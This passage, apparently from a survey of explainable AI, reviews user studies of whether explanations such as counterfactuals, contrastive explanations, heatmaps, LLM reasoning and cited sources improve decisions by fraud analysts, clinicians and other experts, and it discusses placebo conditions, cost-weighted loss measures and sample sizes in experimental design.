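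Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two types with 236 online workers who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. One group got no explanation, and the others got SHAP values, single-point counterfactuals or intervals. The counterfactuals described a house that the AI would have priced 50,000 lower.

Only the group given intervals estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. Röber and colleagues call intervals superior, but they found no significant difference between the three types of explanation. The single-point group also did somewhat better than the group without explanations, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). In a later round, when people had to predict the AI's price for new houses, none of the explanations significantly improved their predictions.

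People with intervals were also more likely to let the AI set the price rather than set it themselves. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. In this task, people generally made larger errors alone than with the AI, so relying on it was often sensible. The researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the study can't show whether intervals would also make people follow a worse model.

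In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) had 127 volunteers learn to predict the output of an app that estimates whether someone is over the drink-driving limit. Volunteers found explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, easier to understand than ones about quantities, such as body weight.

Some volunteers saw counterfactuals, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Others saw plain reasons, such as that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and others saw only the result. Counterfactuals led to better predictions than the result alone, but not better than plain reasons. Volunteers still trusted the counterfactuals more and were more satisfied with them. As with Gajcin and Dusparic's simulated crashes, how much people liked an explanation was a poor guide to how much they had learned from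 it.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with the reader's

When software recommends a different drug from the one a doctor was about to prescribe, she may want to know why the recommended drug is better than her choice, not what would have changed the recommendation. A contrastive explanation answers this question by comparing two outputs for the same patient, whereas a counterfactual compares two versions of the patient. The distinction is less clear when the model has only two possible outputs.

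In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 628 people recruited online, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. For Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive one stated that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. To predict what people would choose, the researchers trained a second model on other volunteers' answers.

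Participants answered five questions without help, 14 with their assigned form of help, and then five more without help. The table shows their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help during the 14 questions | Later score without help |
| --- | --- |
| None | 32% |
| AI's choice and an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
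| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw the ordinary explanation, and their decisions while using the AI were no less accurate. The gain was less than half a question on a five-question test. People took the test straight afterwards, so the gain may not last. The advantage over people who saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise was only marginally significant.

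When people give their own answer first, the software can discuss the exact alternative they chose. But participants who answered first did not learn significantly more than those given the ordinary explanation, and they felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the predicted choice. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to dislike an AI that criticised each decision after they made it.

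The alternative may be easier to predict in medicine, where Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the treatment that guidelines recommend. But contrasting the AI's choice with a predicted alternative could narrow a doctor's attention to two options when neither is right. In the experiment, the predicted alternative was wrong whenever the AI's choice was wrong.

### Moving a counterfactual to a professional's screen

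A developer's tool might show a counterfactual for the pretrial score as "missed court dates 2 → 1, recommendation D → B". The judges' confusion suggests that a version for professionals should start with the real record and make clear that only the software's response is hypothetical. It could say, "This defendant has missed two court dates. If only one of them counted, the software would recommend B instead of D." The dates and any recorded reasons could appear underneath, since the judge next has to decide whether both should count.

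The choice of counterfactual should also depend on the user. A developer may want every change that alters the output, or the smallest one. A professional needs a counterfactual about the input she doubts, so the software should let her choose which input to change. It could also show a counterfactual unprompted when one questionable input changes the recommendation a lot, as in the jump from B to E that would have worried one of the judges.

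A counterfactual's wording needs to match what the professional can observe. Lee and Chew's display showed therapists that a measurement called "MaxShoulderAbduction" would have to fall to 0.65. A therapist watching a video would find it easier to check "if the patient had lifted the arm only to here", with the position drawn on the picture. Where the field has categories, such as normal or raised blood test results, the display can use those, provided it also gives the value at which the software's output changes.

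If the professional already has another option in mind, a contrast with that option may be more useful than a counterfactual. The designer should also leave out changes that look like treatments unless separate evidence shows that they work.

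## Designing a study of whether an explanation improves decisions

Even a carefully chosen and worded explanation may leave people's decisions unchanged or make them worse. To find out, researchers have to compare people who see the explanation with people who see everything except the explanation. The difference in decision quality is the explanation's incremental effect, which Guo and colleagues call its behavioural value.

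### Four conditions to compare

A full study has four conditions. For a fraud analyst deciding whether to approve an online payment, they could be as follows:

| Condition | What the analyst sees | What the comparison with the row above measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case data | Details of the payment, such as the billing address and the time since the last purchase | |
| Prediction | The same, plus the model's fraud score | The effect of the score |
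| Placebo | The same, plus something that looks like an explanation but gives no information about this score | The effect of having an explanation on the screen at all |
| Explanation | The data and the score, plus the real explanation | The effect of the information in the explanation |

A study that compares only "no AI" with "AI plus explanation" costs less, but it measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked online workers whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. People working alone were right 46% of the time, people who saw an AI's recommendation 68%, and people who also saw an explanation 74%. Comparing only the first and last groups would have shown a gain of 28 percentage points, of which the explanation accounted for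 only 6.

An AI's prediction can improve people's decisions without its explanation adding any detectable gain. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 online workers, 50 per group, make predictions about real people. When the task was to predict incomes from census data, workers who saw only an AI's prediction were significantly more accurate than workers without AI. So were workers who also saw a short if-then rule explaining the prediction, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other. When other workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend, neither the prediction nor the explanation made a significant difference.

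### What a placebo explanation is for

An explanation can change people's behaviour without giving them useful information. They may study a case for longer because there is more to read, or follow an AI's advice more often because it seems to come with reasons, as probably happened with the random highlights in Lai and Tan's hotel-review study.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested placebo explanations on 189 people, who decided when fictional Americans should start claiming their state pensions. After answering each of ten practice problems, everyone saw the best age to claim. One group also saw an informative explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group saw a placebo, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. A third group saw no explanation.

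In a test without help, people were off by an average of 2.5 years after informative explanations, 3.1 after placebos and 2.9 after no explanation. The informative group did significantly better than the placebo group, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. The difference in error between the informative and no-explanation groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073), although the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same team, argues that a control group with no explanation is not enough, because almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will please people more than no explanation.

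Researchers disagree about what makes a good placebo explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that used a map of the parts of a picture that naturally catch the eye. This checked whether having any map at all made participants more engaged. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used an explanation written for a different case, with language models standing in for human readers. It raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy.

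Shymanski and colleagues think random or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline. They have a point, because a false explanation can make decisions worse, and a real one could then outperform it without improving decisions. A study that uses this baseline still needs a condition in which participants see the prediction without an explanation.

### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

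An application-grounded study uses the real task, real data and the professionals who do the work. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) ran one with three fraud analysts who reviewed payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model scores every payment, and analysts decide on those where the score is inconclusive. All three already used the system.

They worked in three stages, first with only the data, then also with the model's score, and finally with explanations too. Each explanation listed in plain language the six inputs with the largest attributions, marked red if they made the payment more suspicious and green if they made it less so. The attributions came from LIME or from one of two methods for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP. Explanations from all three methods had the same layout, so that analysts would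 not respond to differences in appearance.

| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
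| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

Analysts were right 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points more often with explanations than with the score alone. Leaving out the score-only condition would again have been misleading, but in the opposite direction. Readers who saw only the SHAP and data-only results would have concluded that explanations slightly reduce accuracy, when it was the score that appeared to reduce it.

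Jesus and colleagues selected the payments so that half were fraudulent. This makes accuracy easy to interpret, since guessing gives 50%, but catching fraud counts for much more than it would at work. Suppose only 15% of payments were fraudulent, and analysts still caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate payments as in the table. They would be right about 77% of the time with the data alone and 79% with SHAP, which would reverse the order. Analysts would probably also become less suspicious if they saw less fraud.

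In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Four of the researchers had worked on the first study. They set the share of fraudulent payments at 15%, as in the retailer's normal business, and measured how much money was lost through wrong decisions rather than how accurate the decisions were. They also added random and irrelevant explanations as placebos.

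None of the three explanation methods significantly changed the losses. Analysts took an average of 51.3 seconds per case with the score alone and between 57.7 and 67.3 seconds with explanations. The slowdown was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter but not for LIME. Over 200 cases, the slowest method would add about 53 minutes of work. Analysts still felt more confident in their decisions when they had explanations. The placebos mattered less than they might have, because there was no reduction in losses that a placebo effect could explain.

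Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial choices in experimental design can lead to wrong conclusions about whether a method is useful. The two studies may conflict less than that conclusion suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first study's gain over the score alone as significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. The second study also changed both the fraud rate and the measure of success, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

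### Counting what errors cost

The second study's measure is the share of possible value that wrong decisions lose:

loss = (3 × missed frauds + 0.8 × blocked sales) / (4 × all legitimate sales)

Each term is the total dollar value of those payments. A missed fraud costs three times its value, a wrongly blocked sale costs 0.8 times its value, and each legitimate sale is worth four times its value to the retailer. Blocking a sale therefore loses only a fifth of its worth, which would make sense if most customers try again. Amarasinghe and colleagues print the weight for missed fraud as −3 but describe it as a penalty of three times the value, so the formula above treats it as a cost.

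If 15 of 100 payments of $100 each are fraudulent, the 85 legitimate sales are worth 85 × $400 = $34,000. An analyst who misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 legitimate sales makes errors that cost 8 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $3,200, or 9.4% of that value. The table compares this analyst with two who make five fewer errors and one who approves every payment.

| | Missed frauds | Blocked sales | Accuracy | Cost of errors | Loss |
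| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First analyst | 8 | 10 | 82% | $3,200 | 9.4% |
| Five fewer blocked sales | 8 | 5 | 87% | $2,800 | 8.2% |
| Five fewer missed frauds | 3 | 10 | 87% | $1,700 | 5.0% |
| Approves everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

The second and third rows show the same gain in accuracy, but avoiding missed frauds reduces the loss by 4.4 percentage points, while avoiding blocked sales reduces it by only 1.2. Someone who approves everything is more accurate than the first analyst but loses far more money. When payments vary in size, the measure also gives more weight to larger ones, so missing one $2,000 fraud counts as much as missing twenty $100 frauds.

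By this measure, the data alone and SHAP would have performed almost equally in the first study, with losses of 11.6% and 11.5%, again assuming a fraud rate of 15%, equal payments and unchanged behaviour by the analysts. If judged by accuracy instead, the data alone does better with balanced cases, but SHAP does better at a realistic fraud rate.

The weights are judgements, and a retailer whose blocked customers go to a competitor would need a weight higher than 0.8. Researchers should therefore agree on the weights with the organisation before collecting data, then check whether other reasonable weights change the conclusion.

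### Few experts and a fixed order

Both fraud studies used only three analysts, so each analyst's habits affect about a third of the results. Having them review more payments would give a more precise estimate for these three people but reveal little about other analysts. Jesus and colleagues attribute the small number to the analysts' limited availability.

The number of cases also limits what a study can detect. Jesus and colleagues calculated that 300 payments for each explanation method would be enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, but a retailer might care about a much smaller one. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two conditions is

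cases needed in each condition ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the typical accuracy. If analysts are right about 60% of the time, detecting a 15-point difference takes about 170 cases in each condition, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,500. The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, so a study in which a few people make many decisions each may need more.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that an explanation has no effect. Researchers can test whether any effect is too small to matter by choosing in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then checking whether the data rule it out. Shymanski and colleagues chose half a year as their limit, and could rule out a difference in error larger than that between people who saw placebo explanations and people who saw none.

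The fraud analysts also went through the stages in a fixed order. Jesus and colleagues wanted them to get used to each kind of information before seeing the next, but the fixed order mixes the effect of the information with the effects of practice and fatigue. The analysts may have been slowest with the data alone partly because that stage came first. Practice is less likely to explain the slowdown in the second study, because it should have made the later stages faster.

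Varying the order solves part of this problem. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated security alerts using four kinds of explanation. The researchers rotated the order with a Latin square, an arrangement in which each kind comes first, second, third and fourth equally often. With kinds A to D, the four orders could be ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

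Rotation doesn't stop people from carrying over what they have learned. If an analyst learns from SHAP charts that the model gives a lot of weight to new email addresses, she will still know it after the charts disappear. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 clinical participants, tried to prevent this by repeatedly telling them that each kind of explanation came from a different AI. Assigning people at random to separate groups avoids the problem, but it takes more people, and experts are scarce.

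Experiments also differ from real work in that participants rarely suffer if they are wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested the effect of consequences on 52 people recruited online, who diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures with advice from an AI. Some could lose a £4.50 bonus and had read that the disease was life-threatening, while the others could lose £1.50 and had read that it was mild.

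People with more at stake took longer, but they followed wrong advice more often. The AI gave no explanations, so the study doesn't show how stakes would change an explanation's effect. But it casts doubt on the assumption that professionals under real pressure will check an AI more carefully than volunteers.

### Why ratings and prediction tests mislead

Satisfaction ratings and people's predictions of the model's output (forward simulation) are much easier to collect than decisions with known outcomes. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether either could replace measuring decisions.

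In a study about food, researchers used two kinds of explanation. One showed four similar plates for which the AI had the fat content, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, other people made their own decisions about the food, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendations and explanations. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time.

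| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the food** | | |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer relying on forward simulation would have treated the explanations as equally good, although similar plates helped people much more when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, people happened to prefer the better explanation. In the second, when they had decisions to make, they preferred the list of ingredients, so a designer following their preferences would have chosen the explanation that left people more likely to accept wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

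The researchers think the two tasks differ because nobody can predict an AI's answer without studying the explanation, whereas someone deciding about the food can ignore it and accept the recommendation. Asking people to think aloud may also change how much attention they pay. When 11 other people thought aloud while deciding about the food, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task.

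Forward simulation also measures a skill that many experts don't need. The fraud analyst can already see the model's score, so she gains nothing from predicting it. She needs to know when the score is wrong. The test better suits developers who want to know how a model will behave on new inputs.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated another easy substitute, scoring an explanation's faithfulness by computer and assuming that a higher score means people will understand the model better. They showed 200 people line graphs that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A highlight marked this stretch, but for three of the four groups the researchers moved the highlight so that it covered only part of the stretch. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, people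 predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

| How much of the right stretch the highlight covered | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People predicted significantly worse at 70% than at 85%, but going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the difference between 100% and 85% could have been due to chance. A developer who improved an explanation method from 55% to 70% could report a better score, but users might notice no benefit. Even with a perfect highlight, fewer than half the people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule.

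Participants' ratings were a poor guide to how well they had understood. At 55%, when people were barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the highlight was perfect. People who gave higher ratings tended to predict better when the highlight was perfect (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43), but this relationship mostly disappeared in the other groups. A designer usually doesn't know how faithful an explanation is, so can't tell whether the ratings reflect understanding.

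The task was artificial, with one simple rule and no real model, and Baer and colleagues measured correctness only by the position of the highlight. They argue that an explanation must at least help people predict an AI's answers (forward simulation), because one that fails to do so in such a simple setting is unlikely to improve real decisions. This requirement seems too strict for explanations that let people check an answer directly, such as Fok and Weld's highlighted sentence about Einstein's birthplace.

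### How rarely researchers test explanations with people

Most papers on explainable AI appear to include no test with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a test with people.

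The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test, and would also have missed an abstract that described the participants only as "24 doctors". Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten tests, the share would still be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which included an evaluation with users. That review covered a narrower group of papers, but its count did not depend on a few phrases in the abstract.

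Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and others included only two or three domain experts. Some researchers recruited students to test tools meant for pilots or doctors. Some only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, and others compared it with an alternative with obvious grammatical or logical errors.

Better studies are scarce partly because each team has to design its own task, recruit experts and obtain cases with known outcomes. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar where researchers worked on experiment designs that other teams could reuse. Shared designs would also make results easier to compare. The two fraud studies were unusually comparable because the second team had access to the same analysts and task.

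## Whether domain experts decide better with explanations

A randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gives some of the clearest medical evidence because it separates the effect of explanations from that of predictions and tests both on a model with a known fault. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

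Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six patients and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

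The table shows how far accuracy moved from its starting level of 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.3 |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, which could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss unrecovered.

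The heatmaps did reveal the fault. In one X-ray, they highlighted bones, whose density indicates age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who didn't have it. To use such a heatmap, a clinician has to work out why a model would rely on bones, then decide that its prediction is unreliable for this patient. A developer who saw the same pattern in a hundred elderly patients would recognize the fault much more easily.

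A real model might have this kind of bias for only some patients. If the bias affected one patient in five, the harm from showing predictions alone (0.2 × 11.3) would roughly cancel the benefit to everyone else (0.8 × 2.9). With heatmaps, the break-even point would be about one patient in three, although the heatmaps' own contribution is uncertain. A hospital would gain more by finding the bias before using the model than by adding heatmaps.

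### Gains that practice might explain

Heatmaps are fairly uninformative, so a better explanation might do more. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version of the system that names and outlines signs of melanoma. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas. In one phase they saw only the system's diagnosis, and in a later phase they also saw its explanation.

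The 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Each extra correct answer adds 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was a little under half a lesion per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

The team's 2024 study had found no significant change in accuracy. The researchers suggest several reasons for the different result. The newer model was more accurate, and it displayed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. Participants also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence after each lesion.

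Practice could also explain some of the 2.8-point gain, because the phase with explanations came second and used the same images. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase may have affected the second, but cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. Even so, a dermatologist who had forgotten a particular lesion could still have improved at the task or learned when the system tends to be wrong. No group went through the images twice with the system's diagnosis but no explanation, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from practice.

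A study of insulin doses has the same problem. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The clinicians reviewed the cases three times, at least a week apart, with more help each time. The researchers measured errors against doses chosen by three specialists.

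| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians made significantly smaller errors with the AI's dose and explanation than with no AI, but adding the explanation to the dose made no significant difference. The four junior clinicians improved significantly with the full system, while the four senior ones barely changed.

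He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations on ten cases without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the contributions in each explanation so that each input was shown with another input's contribution. The benefit, a combined score of accuracy and confidence, shrank or reversed, and junior clinicians were especially likely to do worse. This suggests the clinicians paid attention to what the explanations contained.

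This test could not reveal a weakness in the genuine explanations, which He and colleagues had adjusted to follow medical rules without changing the model that recommended the doses. In the original explanation for one patient, a recent dose cut followed by higher blood sugar lowered the recommended dose, when medically it should have raised it. In the adjusted explanation, this pattern raised the dose. Experts judged 74.3% of the adjusted explanation items fully correct, compared with 52.5% before the adjustment. But if the model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong way, the adjustment would hide the fault. Han and colleagues' experiment suggests that doctors would trust the adjusted explanation more.

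### Reasoning from a language model

Language models can present their reasons as ordinary medical argument. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model.

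| What the radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for its first choice | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

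Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. However, the two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often, which gives little support for this conclusion.

Some of the 7.2 points probably came from more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also led it to get one more case right out of 20, which could add up to five points for radiologists who followed its advice. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all three formats, the reasoning made no significant difference, though they note that this excludes cases where the model's help mattered more. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether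 the model was correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning (p = 0.016).

A hospital choosing how to prompt a model can count the whole 7.2-point gain, since the same prompt produces both the reasoning and the more accurate diagnoses. The added effect of showing radiologists the reasoning is smaller and less certain.

An AI's list of five diagnoses led radiologists to accept far more wrong answers, even though doctors routinely make such lists themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list seems complete, so people stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

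### Reasoning from cited sources

Fok and Weld would expect a cited guideline or textbook to be more useful to a doctor than a heatmap, because the doctor can check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer.

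Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| | Switched to CORA's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
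| No source seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct one. But the study doesn't show that the sources changed their minds. The physicians judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and someone already inclined to accept an answer may be more easily satisfied by its citations. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the 11.8-point gain combines the effects of the answer and the citations.

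The counts also show that following CORA was usually sensible. When a source seemed supportive, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the table. When no source seemed supportive, physicians mostly kept their own answers, although CORA was still right in 50 of 75 decisions. The reported figures imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time overall, more often than the physicians were with its help. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial.

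### What reviews count as a benefit

A single trial may be unrepresentative, and a review can mislead if it combines different comparisons. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that directly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

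The 23 positive results are less encouraging than they appear, because a study could compare explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI. One study the reviewers cite as positive tested 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The total gain was 6.0 percentage points, but the map added only 0.8, which was not significant. The reviewers also note that 31% of the changes people made after seeing the maps were wrong.

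Many of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 at high risk of bias and eight at low risk, partly based on sample size. The neurosurgeon study was one of the eight. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer and became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In a third, 45 emergency physicians saw AI predictions and heatmaps while treating real patients, and their diagnoses did not change. A different hospital study, across three centres, did report a significant improvement.

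*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations affected performance, five (38%) found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In the imaging review, 68% of results were positive.

The reviews cover different studies, so the gap could have several causes. It is consistent, though, with small samples and comparisons against a no-AI baseline making explanations look better. Counts like these can also understate a benefit, because small studies often miss modest improvements.

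### Are examples and concepts better than heatmaps?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters. Feature attributions, mostly heatmaps, appeared in 37 of their 51 studies. Clinicians often rated these explanations highly, but the better studies found little or no improvement in decisions. The reviewers consider example-based explanations (in which they include counterfactuals) and concept-based explanations more promising. They think comparing cases makes clinicians weigh alternatives, whereas clinicians can look at a highlighted region passively.

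This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The strongest study of example-based explanations compared counterfactual images with two kinds of attribution. Its 118 participants preferred the counterfactuals and trusted them more, but they were not medical experts, and the reviewers report advantages in understanding, trust and satisfaction. The evidence on decisions comes from smaller studies. In one study of 16 clinicians, seeing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

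In the largest study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of pregnancy scans useful about three-quarters of the time. These ratings are encouraging for designers but do not show that diagnoses improved. Ten radiologists rated attributions on prostate scans poorly, and a companion study found that attributions did not help radiologists detect lesions. In another study, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations. Because the studies had different designs, they suggest but do not establish that concept-based explanations help more than attributions.

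In a study of six clinicians, explanations that gave scores for medical concepts and comparisons with typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Ud Din and colleagues present this as evidence against attributions, but it counts at least as much against concept scores and example comparisons, the two types of explanation they favour.

### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

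When AI advice is usually right, an explanation can raise people's average accuracy even if it also makes them more likely to follow wrong advice. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so the improvement in its title doesn't account for any errors caused by over-reliance.

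Studies that separate correct from wrong AI advice have conflicting results. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain wrong advice, which is the effect explanations should have.

Only six studies in the imaging review explicitly tested whether explanations reduced over-reliance, and two reported that they did. Both used explanations designed for this purpose. One presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of highlighting the image. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without numerical details.

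An explanation that puts people off wrong advice may also put them off right advice, as counterfactuals did with Lee and Chew's therapists.

### Does seniority protect people?

Senior professionals seem somewhat better at resisting wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which language models wrote some of the explanations. Laypeople became more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced primary care doctors were more resistant to its errors.

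This resistance can also make experts ignore good advice. Of the ten studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured acceptance by seniority, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often than others, and five found no clear relationship. Nine studies found that AI improved performance by similar amounts at different levels of expertise, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more.

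These results concern AI advice whether or not it came with an explanation. The evidence on explanations is sparser and less consistent. In a study by He and colleagues, junior clinicians gained most from good explanations and were most vulnerable to faulty ones. In 2025, Chanda and colleagues found no relationship between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they gained from explanations. Jackson and colleagues reviewed one study in which explanations of uncertain predictions helped experts but not non-experts, and another in which experts who found the explanations useful performed worse.

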